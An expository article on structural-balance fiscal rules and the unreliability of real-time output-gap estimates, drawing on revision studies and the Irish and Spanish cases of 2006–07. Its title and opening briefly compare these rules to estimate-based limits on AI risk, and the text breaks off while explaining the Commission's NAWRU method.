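# Fiscal rules anchored on unobservable quantities: the structural balance, the output gap and lessons for limits on AI risk

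## What a structural balance is and why it cannot be observed

A fiscal rule is a standing numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. The simplest kind caps the deficit at a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. Since about 2000, Chile, Switzerland, Germany and the European Union have adopted a more refined kind, which limits the structural balance. This is the budget balance a government would have if the economy were neither booming nor slumping and there were no unusual receipts or payments that year.

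No statistical office measures the normal level. Economists estimate it, and they keep revising their estimate for a given year long after the year is over. A budget can therefore meet the limit when parliament passes it but break the limit under the estimates made three years later. A ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI would also limit an estimate, and governments have more experience with such limits in budgeting than in AI.

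### Why rule-makers took the cycle out

Suppose a country normally runs a deficit of 2% of GDP, under a plain ceiling of 3%. In a recession, output falls 4% below normal, tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise. The deficit reaches 4% without any new government decision. To get back to the ceiling, the government has to cut spending or raise taxes by 1% of GDP in the middle of the slump. In a boom of the same size, the deficit disappears, and the ceiling allows new spending worth 3% of GDP when the economy least needs it. Economists call a policy procyclical if it loosens the budget in booms or tightens it in slumps, and so amplifies the cycle.

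*The Cyclically Adjusted Budget Balance in EU Fiscal Policymaking* (Larch and Turrini, 2010) traces the idea of correcting for this to the 1950s, when economists adjusted the American budgets of the 1930s for the effect of unemployment. After the adjustment, the deficits that had worried President Hoover at the start of the Depression looked less alarming. The first calculations estimated what the budget would have been at full employment. Because economies run below full employment on average, later versions used a benchmark nearer the middle of the cycle, potential output, which is the output an economy could sustain without overheating or idle resources. The European Union adopted the adjustment after experience with rules based only on headline figures. Sebastiaan Wijsman of KU Leuven argues that this focus on headline figures led to procyclical policies between 1998 and 2005.

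### The formula

The calculation takes one line, with every term in percent of GDP:

structural balance = actual balance − (semi-elasticity × output gap) − one-off items

The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential output. It is positive in a boom and negative in a slump. One-off items include the proceeds of a property sale or a tax amnesty, which raise the balance, and the cost of rescuing a bank, which lowers it. A balance corrected for the cycle but not for one-offs is called the cyclically adjusted balance. *Adjusting the budget balance for the business cycle* (Mourre, Astarita and Princen, 2014) uses "structural" only for the balance after both corrections.

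The semi-elasticity is the change in the budget balance, in points of GDP, when the output gap changes by one point. It averages 0.5 in the European Union, ranging from about 0.3 in Bulgaria to 0.63 in France (Mourre and Poissonnier, 2019, *What Drives the Responsiveness of the Budget Balance to the Business Cycle*). Most of this response comes from spending. When GDP falls by 1%, tax revenue also falls by roughly 1%, so revenue as a share of GDP hardly changes. Spending on schools and pensions does not fall, so its share of GDP rises. Such spending, which includes everything except unemployment benefits, is about 46% of GDP in the EU and contributes 0.46 to the semi-elasticity. Unemployment benefits add almost 0.1, and the effects of the various taxes roughly cancel out.

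Suppose a government runs a deficit of 2.5% of GDP while the output gap is estimated at −3%, with a semi-elasticity of 0.5 and no one-offs. The slump accounts for 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points of the deficit, so the structural deficit is 1.0%. Two years later, economists revise their estimate of that year's gap to −1%. The slump now accounts for only 0.5 points, and the structural deficit rises to 2.0%, even though the revenue and spending figures have not changed. If the rule allowed a structural deficit of up to 1.5%, the revision would mean that a government first judged compliant had broken it.

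Wijsman infers from this that such a rule may excuse undisciplined governments and punish disciplined ones. But he found no evidence in the European Commission's database of national fiscal rules that cyclically adjusted rules work less well than others. Measurement error is a real drawback of cyclically adjusted rules, and headline ceilings have drawbacks too.

The semi-elasticity is also an estimate, but a much steadier one. Mourre and Poissonnier compare the Commission's 2014 and 2018 values, and the largest change for any country is 0.06, for Spain. With an output gap of −3%, a change of that size moves the structural balance by less than 0.2 points, compared with a full point in the example above. However, a constant semi-elasticity does not capture years in which tax receipts grow much faster than GDP. Larch and Turrini describe how this happened in Europe in the late 1990s. The formula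 attributed only part of the windfall to the cycle, so the rest looked like a lasting improvement, and several governments cut taxes or raised spending because of it.

### Two ways to estimate potential output

One method is a statistical filter. The economist draws a smooth line through the record of past output and treats the line as potential output. The best-known filter is the work of Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott. Write yₜ for output in period t (usually its logarithm) and gₜ for the trend. The Hodrick–Prescott trend is the series g that makes this sum as small as possible:

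Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ [(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first part grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend's growth changes from one period to the next. The number λ sets the weight on the second part. At λ = 0 the trend equals the data and the gap is always zero; as λ goes to infinity the trend becomes a straight line.

Nearly everyone sets λ at 1,600 for quarterly data. Hodrick and Prescott chose that number by supposing that a large cyclical movement within a quarter would be about 5% and a large change in the trend's growth about one-eighth of a percent. The ratio is 40, and its square is 1,600. Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, instead estimated the ratio from the data for several standard American series and got values of λ around 1 or lower. At λ = 1 the trend follows the data so closely that hardly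 any gap remains, so the size of the estimated cycle depends heavily on a convention. Hamilton would drop the filter and define the cycle as the error in a simple forecast made two years earlier.

The other method, the production function, builds potential output from its ingredients. In the usual version

potential output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the capital stock, L is the labour the economy could employ without pushing up inflation, A is the normal level of productivity, and α is capital's share of income, often about a third. Potential labour in turn is the working-age population times the normal participation rate times normal hours, less the unemployment that would persist in ordinary times. This has an attraction for finance ministries, because an official can explain why potential output has changed: fewer workers, say, or less investment.

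The production function method still depends on unobservable quantities. Statisticians can measure population and, with some difficulty, capital, but they have to estimate normal productivity and normal unemployment, often with a Hodrick–Prescott or similar filter. If economists raise their estimate of normal unemployment from 8% to 12%, their estimate of potential labour falls by a little over 4% and, with α at 0.35, their estimate of potential output falls by nearly 3%. Errors of this size are plausible, since Staiger, Stock and Watson found in the 1990s that estimates of the normal unemployment rate in the United States were very imprecise.

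### The end-point problem

Trend estimates are least reliable for the latest period, which is the one a fiscal rule needs, because later data are not yet available. In an invented example, output grows by 2 a year from 100 to 106, then jumps to 113 in the fifth year. An economist estimates the trend that year using the Hodrick–Prescott filter with λ = 100, a common choice for annual data. When the economist applies the filter again four years later, the trend estimate for year 5 depends on how output moved in between.

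| Data in hand | Output | Trend in year 5 | Output gap in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 100, 102, 104, 106, 113 | 111.0 | +1.8% |
| Years 1–9, the boom collapses | the same, then 110, 112, 114, 116 | 108.7 | +4.0% |
| Years 1–9, the boom lasts | the same, then 115, 117, 119, 121 | 110.8 | +2.0% |

In year 5 the data are the same whether the boom will last or collapse, and the filter's estimate of the output gap is close to the value that would be right if the boom lasts. If the boom collapses, the true gap in year 5 was more than twice the estimate. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, the structural balance for that year is then revised down by 1.1% of GDP.

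In the middle of a series, a trend that rises to meet a one-year jump must come down again afterwards, and both movements add to the second part of the sum. At the end of the series, there are no later figures to bring the trend back down, so the trend that minimises the sum follows the latest figure much more closely. St-Amant and van Norden (1997), in *Measurement of the output gap*, calculated the weights for quarterly data with λ at 1,600. The last quarter carries 20% of the weight in the trend at the end of the sample, whereas no quarter carries more than 6% in mid-sample. For Canada, they found gaps that were usually below 3% of GDP, while the mid-sample and end-of-sample estimates often differed by as much as 2%.

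For a fiscal rule, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. In a boom, the latest figures pull the estimated trend up, so the output gap looks too small and the structural balance looks too healthy. In a slump, they pull the trend down, so the structural balance looks worse than it is. In both cases the rule tends to be procyclical, which is the problem the adjustment was supposed to fix.

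A better filter than Hodrick-Prescott would help only up to a point, because part of the information about this year's gap does not exist yet. St-Amant and van Norden point out that if an overheated economy tends to grow slowly afterwards, later growth is evidence of how overheated it was. The standard remedy is to forecast output for some years ahead and run the filter over the data and forecasts together. In the invented example, a forecaster who expects the boom to last will then report a gap of about 2%, while one who expects it to collapse will report 4%. Larch and Turrini therefore treat assessing the current cycle as fundamentally a forecasting problem. Whoever makes the forecast also has considerable influence over the structural balance.

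### Three sources of revision

A revision is the difference between a later estimate for a given year and the real-time estimate, the one available when the government made its budget decision. Revisions have three causes. First, statistical offices correct the data, for example by raising last year's GDP growth from 1.8% to 2.3%. Second, forecasts prove wrong, whether an economist made them explicitly or they were implicit in a filter. This is the only cause of revisions in the invented series. Third, economists re-estimate the trend itself because the longer record changes their view of, say, how fast productivity normally grows.

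Data revisions can change a structural balance through both GDP and the budget figures. *Can We Rely on Real Time Figures for Cyclically Adjusted Budget Balances?* (Hughes Hallett, Kattai and Lewis, 2009) tracks 19 rich countries through successive issues of the OECD's *Economic Outlook* from 1995 to 2008. It attributes around half of the real-time error in cyclically adjusted balances to the cyclical correction and around half to revisions of the deficit ratio. The worked example above held the deficit fixed, so it omits the second source of error, which also affects a plain deficit ceiling. The paper also tests a crude alternative to the OECD's estimates, a Hodrick–Prescott filter run over the data plus five years of mechanical forecasts. This predicted the OECD's final figures better than the OECD's real-time estimates did.

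### Orphanides and van Norden on the American record

*The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001), a working paper published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2002, made the problem widely known, though it covered only the output gap. Orphanides and van Norden wanted to find out what an economist would have concluded about the American economy in each quarter from 1966 to 1997 using only the data available at the time. They applied eight methods to the output figures as they stood in each quarter and kept only the newest estimate from each run to form the real-time series. They then applied the same methods once to the data of early 2000 and called the results final, though they acknowledged that output figures do not stay final for long.

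Three of the methods fit a fixed trend: a straight line, a line with a break at the end of 1973, and a quadratic curve. The fourth is the Hodrick–Prescott filter. The other four, named after their inventors, are statistical models in which random shocks affect both the trend and the cycle. Of these, the Kuttner and Gerlach–Smets models also use inflation to estimate the gap.

| Method | Typical size of final gap (standard deviation) | Typical revision (root mean square) | Of which data corrections alone | Real-time and final gap of opposite sign |
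|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Broken line | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Quadratic | 2.72 | 2.91 | 1.06 | 35% |
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | 49% |
| Watson | 2.37 | 2.78 | 1.19 | 42% |
| Kuttner | 3.63 | 3.97 | 1.14 | 49% |
| Harvey–Clark | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Gerlach–Smets | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 41% |

*Gaps and revisions in percentage points. The sources of revision partly offset one another, so the parts do not add up to the total.*

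For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. With five of them, the real-time estimate put the economy on the wrong side of potential output in more than 40% of quarters, little better than chance. The errors also persisted, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.96 between one quarter's revision and the next, so a government that misjudged the gap in one budget would probably misjudge it the same way in the next. At the peaks of the business cycle, all eight methods put the gap too low on average, the Hodrick–Prescott filter by 2.4 points. At a semi-elasticity of 0.5, that error would make the structural balance look stronger than it was by 1.2% of GDP at the top of the boom.

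The paper concludes that the errors came mainly from the unreliable trend at the end of the sample, and less from data that were later corrected. To separate the two, it ran each method on the final data cut off at each date, so that these estimates differed from the real-time ones only through data corrections. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the corrections alone moved the estimate by 0.66 points and the arrival of later quarters moved it by 1.60, so perfect statistics would have left most of the problem. For the four statistical models, the paper could also separate the effect of wrong implicit forecasts from that of re-estimating the trend. Re-estimation mattered most in the Watson and Kuttner models, but hardly mattered in Harvey–Clark, where nearly all the revision came from using later data to correct the forecasts. Gerlach–Smets is an exception, because data corrections there were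 about as large as the effect of re-estimation. Using inflation did not make the estimates more reliable, because the extra parameters introduced their own errors.

Bad assumptions about trend growth explain only some of the large revisions. The straight line, Watson and Kuttner methods all assume that trend growth stays constant, and American growth slowed during the period, so their revisions partly reflect that assumption. But the Hodrick–Prescott filter lets trend growth vary, and it still missed by more than the typical gap. Expert judgement did no better. Revisions to the Federal Reserve staff's own estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had a root mean square of 2.84 points, against a standard deviation of 2.44 for the gap. Revisions also understate the error, because the final figure is itself an estimate. In the Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets models, the 95% confidence band around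 the final gap included zero in virtually every quarter over three decades, so even with hindsight, an economist using those models could almost never say with confidence whether the economy had been above or below potential.

Later studies disagree about how far this still holds. Edge and Rudd (2016), in *Real-time properties of the Federal Reserve's output gap*, found that the staff's estimates from the mid-1990s onward were more reliable than earlier studies had suggested. Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, repeated the comparison with a final series that included the revisions made after the global financial crisis, and most of the improvement disappeared. The old downward bias was gone, but the revisions were still as large as the gap itself. Judgement may partly explain why official estimates vary so much. *Monitoring the Economy in Real Time* (2022) compares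 model estimates with those of the US Congressional Budget Office and attributes the greater variability of the official gap to the office's larger judgemental revisions, not simply to corrected data.

Newer models may do better. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) reports estimates that from 2017 onward are close to their final values, though the test only approximated real-time conditions. But fiscal rules need very precise estimates. Bruegel's *Uncertainty over output gap and structural-balance estimates remains elevated* (2019) puts the typical one-year revision of a structural balance in the European Union at about 0.5% of GDP, which is also the improvement EU rules then required of a government in a normal year.

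## Ireland, Spain and the European record of revisions

In a strong boom, revisions can be several times larger than that half a point. In 2007 Ireland and Spain both had budget surpluses and comfortably passed the EU's structural test. Their debts, at 25% and 36% of GDP, were among the lowest in the EU. Two years later each had a deficit of more than 10% of GDP, and economists were reassessing how sound the surpluses had been.

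### The estimates for 2006 and 2007

The Stability and Growth Pact, which contains the EU's budget rules, gives each government a medium-term objective for its structural balance. For Ireland and Spain the objective was zero, a balanced budget in structural terms. The European Commission's *Ireland* (2008) and *Spain* (2008), two staff assessments based on forecasts from autumn 2007, put output slightly below potential in both countries. This made the structural surpluses a little larger than the actual ones, and the staff judged that each government met its objective "by a large margin".

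| | Output gap, as estimated in autumn 2007 | Structural balance, as estimated in autumn 2007 | Later estimates of the structural balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland 2006 | −0.5 | +3.1 | about +1.6 (Commission, 2024) | −1.5 |
| | | | −5.7 (IMF, 2009) | −8.8 |
| Ireland 2007 | −0.7 | +1.2 | about −1.7 (Commission, 2024) | −2.9 |
| | | | −8.7 (IMF, 2009) | −9.9 |
| Spain 2006 | −0.6 | +2.1 | −0.1 or lower (Commission, 2023) | at least −2.2 |
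| Spain 2007 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 (Commission, 2019) | −1.8 |
| | | | −0.1 or lower (Commission, 2023) | at least −2.1 |

*Output gaps in percent of potential output, balances in percent of GDP, differences in points of GDP.*

The Spanish figures are fairly consistent. *Análisis de la posición estructural de las administraciones públicas en tiempo real* (Burriel, González-Díez and colleagues, 2020), a study by Bank of Spain economists, reports that the Commission estimated Spain's structural balance for 2007 at +2.3% in spring 2008 and at +0.2% in autumn 2019. In the Commission data of May 2023, republished by the statistics site DBnomics, Spain's cyclically adjusted balance is no better than −0.1% in any year. The Commission recorded no one-off items for Spain in 2006 and 2007, so the cyclically adjusted and structural balances are the same for those years. The figure for Spain's actual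 surplus in 2007, 2.2%, has hardly changed since, so about two points of it are now attributed to the boom. At a semi-elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6, that implies an output gap of 3% to 4%, whereas the Commission had estimated a small negative one.

The Irish figures differ much more. The Commission's 2024 data, also from DBnomics, show a cyclically adjusted balance before interest payments of +2.6% of GDP for 2006 and −0.8% for 2007. Interest cost Ireland about 1% of GDP a year, and subtracting it gives the +1.6% and −1.7% in the table. A second series in the same database, which uses trend GDP as the benchmark instead of potential output, shows a balance of −1.2% for 2006 and −5.2% for 2007 (DBnomics). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) produced the most pessimistic figures in 2009, when it also put the 2007 output gap at 7.1%. Even with hindsight, estimates of Ireland's position in 2007 span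 seven percentage points of GDP. All of them show a structural deficit for that year, but for 2006 some show a surplus and others a deficit.

Comparing the institutions' estimates would not have helped at the time. O'Leary's *External Surveillance of Irish Fiscal Policy During the Boom* (2010) collects the first estimates that the Commission, the IMF and the OECD published after the end of each year. For 2006, they put the cyclically adjusted surplus at 3.0%, 2.7% and 2.5%. All three institutions used essentially the same method, so their agreement was little evidence that the method worked in Ireland.

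### What the rule would have allowed

With a structural surplus of 2% of GDP in 2007 and an objective of zero, Spain could have cut taxes or raised spending by two points of GDP and still complied. Ireland had 3.1 points of room in 2006 and 1.2 in 2007. On the later estimates, Spain had practically no room, and Ireland in 2007 needed to improve its structural balance by between 1.7 and 8.7 points, which would take about three to seventeen years at the EU's benchmark pace of 0.5 points a year.

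The misjudged output gap would also have affected how fast the two countries had to adjust. The rules required an adjustment of more than 0.5 points a year in good times, as Bruegel notes, but the Commission's staff classified 2007 as "neutral times" in both countries.

Neither government faced pressure to save more. In 2006 the Council of the European Union, where the member states' ministers meet, called Ireland's strategy "a good example of fiscal policies conducted in compliance with the Pact". Ireland's budget for 2007 then cut taxes by a net 0.6% of GDP, and current spending grew faster than nominal GDP that year, as it had in every year since 2001. The Council's *Updated stability programme of Spain, 2007-2010* adopted the staff's wording about a large margin.

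The mistake affected Spanish policy mainly after the boom. According to Burriel and colleagues, the government thought it had considerable room to fight the recession. It refunded €400 to each taxpayer, financed investment by local authorities and abolished the wealth tax. On the real-time figures, the structural balance fell from +2.3% of GDP in 2007 to −8.7% in 2009. Burriel and colleagues call this a discretionary stimulus of 11% of GDP, which seems too high. The standard formula treats any fall in receipts that the output gap does not explain as a policy decision, and some of the fall was probably lost property revenue.

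A plain deficit ceiling would have been even looser than the structural rule. Ireland ran a surplus of 2.9% of GDP in 2006, so a 3% deficit limit would have left it almost six points of room, nearly twice as much as the structural objective did. The bad estimates removed most of the extra caution that the structural rule was supposed to provide, but they did not make it worse than the simple ceiling.

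### Property revenue that no output gap captured

Much of the Irish error would have remained even if someone had known the true output gap. After 2000, Irish growth shifted from exports to construction, which brings in unusually large amounts of tax. O'Leary reports that capital taxes and stamp duties (taxes on property sales, among other things) rose from 6.6% of tax revenue in 2002 to nearly 16% in 2006. If their share had stayed at the 2002 level, revenue in 2006 would have been lower by roughly 2.5% of GDP, close to the whole surplus.

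Tax receipts also repeatedly exceeded the budget forecasts, by a total of €9 billion between 2003 and 2006. Capital taxes and stamp duties accounted for €6 billion of this, and value-added tax, which benefited from sales of new homes, for another €2 billion. The government used part of the windfall to fund permanent spending and to remove people from income tax. The share of earners who paid no income tax rose from 28% in 2000 to 40% in 2007.

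A constant semi-elasticity misses windfalls of this kind, as it did in the late 1990s. The Commission and the OECD assumed that Ireland's receipts would fall by 1.14% for each 1% fall in GDP. Between 2007 and 2009 they fell by about 1.8% for each 1%, even though the government was raising tax rates. Receipts from capital taxes fell by 5.6% for each 1% fall in GDP, and those from stamp duties by 5.1%.

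The IMF's re-estimate put Ireland's 2007 output gap at 7.1% and its structural deficit at 8.7%. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, a gap of that size explains about 3.6 points of the balance. The European Commission (2009) gives the actual surplus for that year as 0.2%, so the standard formula would produce a structural deficit of about 3.4%. At that semi-elasticity, the output gap cannot explain the remaining five points. Most likely, the IMF treated a large part of the property revenue as temporary.

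Spain had a milder version of the same problem, and the Commission's staff partly recognised it. In their 2008 assessment, they reported that tax receipts had risen by about 4¼ points of GDP since the mid-1990s, helped by a "tax-rich growth pattern". They also attributed part of the fall in the structural surplus expected for 2008 to the fading housing boom. A structural surplus that shrinks because a housing boom ends was partly cyclical to begin with, but the published figure, which determined compliance, was not corrected for this.

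### Revised accounts and a re-estimated trend

Changes in the actual budget balance account for a smaller part of the Irish revision, 0.7 of the 2.9 points. In its autumn forecast, the Commission expected a surplus of 0.9% of GDP for 2007. The figure was 0.5% in the government's own December programme and 0.2% in the 2009 report. Most of this change is probably forecast error rather than a correction of the accounts, because the year was not over when the Commission made its estimate. In Spain the actual surplus turned out better than forecast.

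The re-estimated trend mattered more. In autumn 2007 the Commission put Ireland's potential growth at 5.9% for 2006 and 5.2% for 2007, slightly above actual growth in both years. For Spain it estimated 3.5% and 3.7%, against actual growth of 3.9% and 3.8%. The method treated boom-year growth as normal. O'Leary blames the production function, which does not distinguish between sectors. By 2007 construction employed almost 14% of Irish workers, compared with 5–7% in other advanced economies. Builders completed 93,000 homes in 2006, when estimates of underlying demand were around 60,000 to 65,000. The method counted the workers building the surplus homes as labour the economy could sustainably employ.

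Once the data included the crash, estimates of trend output fell, as expected from the end-point problem. Burriel and colleagues find large downward revisions of potential output for 2007 in Ireland and Spain, and also in Greece, Italy, Finland, Denmark and Luxembourg. The estimates for Germany, Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands hardly changed. Most of the countries with large revisions had either an intense boom before 2008 or very weak growth afterwards.

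The later estimates can also be wrong. The economist Fatas argues that Europe's spending cuts and tax rises after the crisis lowered potential output. Trend estimates carry some of that later weakness back into earlier years, so the 2007 trend may now look too low, and the structural balance too weak, partly because of what governments did afterwards.

The Commission might have done better with what it knew in 2007. For a Commission series, de Manuel Aramendía and Raciborski (2015) examined an alternative method for Ireland that also uses property prices and bank credit. They conclude that it would have supported a more cautious assessment during the boom. This is encouraging, but they already knew which kind of boom had gone wrong. An economist in 2005 would have had to choose property and credit in advance from many possible warning signs.

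The Irish finance ministry set out its reservations about the method in 2000 and repeated them in later years. In 2003 the Commission warned of "a particularly large margin of error" in output gaps for Ireland. The OECD wrote in 2006 that even a soft landing of the housing market would substantially weaken the structural balance. In its *Council opinion of 27 February 2007 on the updated stability programme*, the Council of the European Union named a sharp fall in construction and house prices as an important risk. These warnings did not change the figures, and the recommendations stayed mild. The OECD, for example, advised a balanced budget or a small surplus, which Ireland exceeded that same year. O'Leary suspects that the institutions had also grown used to seeing Ireland as a model, and he notes that a uniform method is convenient for an organisation assessing many countries.

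### Revisions across Europe

Ireland and Spain are extreme cases, but large revisions are common. *Structural Balance Targeting and Output Gap Uncertainty*, by the IMF economists Tereanu, Tuladhar and Simone (2014), examines past revisions of actual and potential growth in the European Union and finds that output-gap estimates changed by almost 1½% of potential GDP on average. At a semi-elasticity of 0.5, this moves the structural balance by about 0.75 percentage points, or a year and a half of adjustment at the EU's benchmark pace. The paper also finds that revisions of potential GDP contributed significantly to revisions of the cyclically adjusted primary balance (the balance before interest payments), especially in the crisis years.

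Central Banking's *Revisions to output gap estimates can skew fiscal stabilisers, IMF says* links the result to the usual advice to let automatic stabilisers work, which means letting the deficit widen by itself in a slump. The advice makes sense if output will recover. If potential output has fallen too, part of the extra deficit is permanent, and the government learns this only when the estimates change.

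Zsolt Darvas, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, made a simpler comparison in *The structural budget balance limbo*, using the estimates that the Commission, the IMF and the OECD publish each spring. For example, he compared the estimate for 2013 published in spring 2014 with the one published a year later. The average size of the revisions across countries, whether up or down, was between 0.3 and 1.0% of GDP in normal years and much larger in crisis years. The revisions were larger still when he started from the estimate for the current year, which includes a forecast.

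The EU's annual requirement concerns the change in the structural balance, so Darvas also looked at revisions to the yearly change. These were typically between 0.5 and 1.0 points. A government that made exactly the required half-point improvement could therefore find a year later that, on the revised figures, it had made no improvement or twice as much as required. The three institutions' revisions were similar in size, so using the IMF's estimates instead of the Commission's would not have solved the problem.

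The institutions also disagree with one another about the same year. In Darvas's 2019 comparison of 18 countries, the highest and lowest estimates typically differed by 1.7% of GDP for the output gap and about 1% for the structural balance. For Italy in 2018, the Commission estimated a structural deficit of 2.2% and the OECD estimated 1.4%, a difference equal to more than a year and a half of benchmark adjustment. Darvas concluded that the EU should drop the rules that rely on the structural balance.

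### Were the unobservable quantities to blame?

Burriel and colleagues challenge part of this diagnosis. They compared the Commission's first estimates for 14 EU countries and the United Kingdom for each year from 2003 onwards, published the following spring, with those published in autumn 2019. They find that the Commission initially overestimated the structural balance by 1.22 points on average for 2003–2007, while the average revision for 2008–2015 was close to zero. They split the revisions by source and attribute most of the early error to data that statisticians later corrected, not to potential output.

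| Source of the revision | Average effect on the structural balance, 2003–07 | Middle half of cases, 2003–07 | Average effect, 2008–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual budget balance | −0.48 | −0.69 to +0.17 | −0.14 |
| GDP | −0.53 | −0.97 to −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Potential output | −0.27 | −0.96 to +0.32 | +0.17 |
| Semi-elasticity and prices | +0.06 | −0.02 to +0.12 | +0.21 |
| Total | −1.22 | −1.85 to −0.43 | +0.06 |

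*Points of GDP, calculated from the revision statistics of Burriel and colleagues. The middle half leaves out the lowest and the highest quarter of the cases.*

The budget balance and GDP together explain about one of the 1.22 points. Greece and Portugal, for instance, had much larger deficits than they first reported, and most countries grew faster during the boom than the early figures showed. Potential output accounts for only 0.27 points. This breakdown fits reasonably well with Hughes Hallett and colleagues' earlier finding that about half of the real-time error came from the deficit figures.

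Burriel and colleagues disagree with Tereanu and colleagues and with Darvas less than it seems, because their averages measure different things. Burriel and colleagues keep the signs in their main averages, so an upward revision in one country cancels a downward one in another. This is the right way to test for bias, but it does not show how large a typical error is. In 2008–2015, when the bias was about zero, half of all revisions fell outside a range from −0.49 to +0.42 points. Any one government had a roughly even chance of a revision about as large as the annual adjustment. The middle column of the table also shows that revisions of potential output varied more between cases than revisions of GDP or the budget balance, though they had the smallest average.

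How much of the revision counts as "data" also depends on the accounting. When statisticians raise their figure for GDP, the output gap widens only if potential output does not rise as well. Burriel and colleagues assign the effect of the higher GDP to data and record any change in potential output separately. But economists estimate potential output from GDP, and they could have read the extra growth of 2003–2007 as a sign of higher potential, which would have left the gap about the same. They now read it as part of a boom, which is a judgement about an unobservable quantity. If one instead counts everything that passes through the output gap, the cyclical correction accounts for 0.74 of the 1.22 points, or about 60%.

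The study's definitions of GDP and potential output also limit what it can find. It rebuilds both levels from growth over the previous five years to keep changes in statistical methods out of the results, so an error in the trend that goes back further does not count as a revision. The study also starts from the first estimate published after the year has ended. A finance minister drafts the budget before the year begins and has to rely on forecasts, so the error at the time of the decision is likely to be larger than the one the study measures.

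The measured size of revisions also depends on how long one waits. Darvas tracks them for only a year. Burriel and colleagues find that, for the years 2003 to 2009, the first published structural balance differed from the 2019 figure by an average of 1.28 points, ignoring signs. The estimate published in the fifth spring after each year still differed by 0.62 points. Someone checking compliance four years after the first estimate would therefore have seen only about half of the eventual correction.

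Revisions to the Commission's figures for Ireland do not show one error, because the old and new figures both use the standard semi-elasticity and so count most of the property windfall as lasting revenue. This probably explains why the Commission's estimate for 2007 has moved by about three points since the boom, while the IMF's re-estimate was almost ten points lower. Studies of revisions, including those by Darvas and by Tereanu and colleagues, therefore tend to understate how wrong a structural balance can be.

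Spain does not fit the average pattern of Burriel and colleagues well either. The figure for its actual budget balance hardly changed after first publication, and nearly all of the revision to its structural balance for 2007 came from the cyclical component. Revisions were also sizeable after 2008. The Commission first put Spain's structural balance for 2013 at −2.8%, but the 2019 estimate was −0.9%. Spain had therefore appeared to have a structural deficit three times as large as later estimated, during a deep slump and a dispute over how to measure structural unemployment. Burriel and colleagues still defend the austerity of those years, because Spain's position in 2009 was about as bad as it looked at the time and markets were under strain. They attribute the harm to overestimating the room for manoeuvre during the boom.

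Their results weaken the case for returning to a plain deficit rule, because about 0.5 of the 1.22 points came from the budget balance itself, and that error would also have affected a deficit ceiling.

The errors were also partly predictable. In the data for 2003–2012, each extra point of GDP growth was associated with a later upward revision of 0.2 points to the cyclical component, which lowered the estimated structural balance by the same amount. A cautious finance ministry could subtract this in advance. The deduction would have been about 1.1 points for Ireland in 2006, when growth was 5.7%, and about 0.8 points for Spain in 2007, when growth was 3.8%. Ireland would then have had a structural surplus of about 2% of GDP and Spain one of 1.2%, and both governments would still have comfortably met their objective.

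## The European Union's structural deficit rules and the disputes over method

The European Union gave the structural balance more legal force between 2011 and 2013, despite the failures of 2006 and 2007. Estimates of potential output were falling across southern Europe at the time. Overoptimistic estimates had imposed no burden on the Irish and Spanish governments during the boom, but a pessimistic estimate in the slump meant spending cuts, and governments began to dispute the method.

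### How the estimate became law

The 2005 reform of the Stability and Growth Pact defined each country's medium-term objective in terms of the structural balance. In 2011 a package of EU laws defined a significant deviation as a shortfall of 0.5% of GDP in one year, or 0.25% a year over two years, and added financial sanctions for euro-area countries. The one-year threshold is about as large as the typical one-year revision of the estimated structural balance. The fiscal treaty, in force since 1 January 2013, required euro-area governments to keep their structural deficits below 0.5% of GDP, as Bruegel's *Blogs review* records, with a looser limit of 1% for countries with low debt.

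Spain had already written a limit on structural deficits into its constitution in September 2011, and a law of April 2012 banned such deficits with a few exceptions. Sabido Martín and Sabido Martín point out in *Problemas y posibilidades del déficit público estructural como objetivo de estabilidad presupuestaria* that the same law obliges the government to use the Commission's method. A technical decision in Brussels could therefore change what Spanish law required.

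The estimate determined whether a country had reached its objective and, if not, how far away it was. The output gap also affected how quickly the country had to adjust, because the rules required less adjustment in bad times.

### The method the member states agreed

The Commission's production function gives labour a weight of 0.65 and capital a weight of 0.35 in every country. Officials use the actual capital stock and estimate normal productivity with a statistical filter that also draws on business surveys of spare capacity. For normal unemployment they use the NAWRU (non-accelerating wage rate of unemployment), the rate below which wage growth should rise and above which it should fall. *The European Commission's New NAIRU* (Gechert, Rietzler and Tober, 2014) cites Commission figures in which raising the NAWRU by one point makes the measured output gap in a slump 0.65 points smaller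 on average. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, this reclassifies about 0.3% of GDP from cyclical to structural deficit.

The Commission does the technical work and presents it to national officials in the Output Gap Working Group. The group reports to the Economic Policy Committee, where the member states decide on the method. A blogger who writes as John Doe, quoted in the Bruegel review, says that many delegates did not master the methods and asked few questions. According to Sabido Martín and Sabido Martín, no single document sets out every step, which makes the calculation almost impossible for outsiders to replicate. They also see no economic or statistical justification for one of the method's conventions, the assumption that the output gap closes within five years.

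### Why the NAWRU follows actual unemployment

The Commission infers the NAWRU from labour costs. Until 2014 it used this relationship for nearly all countries:

change in the growth rate of unit labour costs = −β × (unemployment rate − NAWRU)

Unit labour costs are wage costs per unit of output, and β is a positive number that economists estimate from the data. The left-hand side is the change in the growth rate of unit labour costs, so the equation implies excess unemployment only while that growth keeps slowing.

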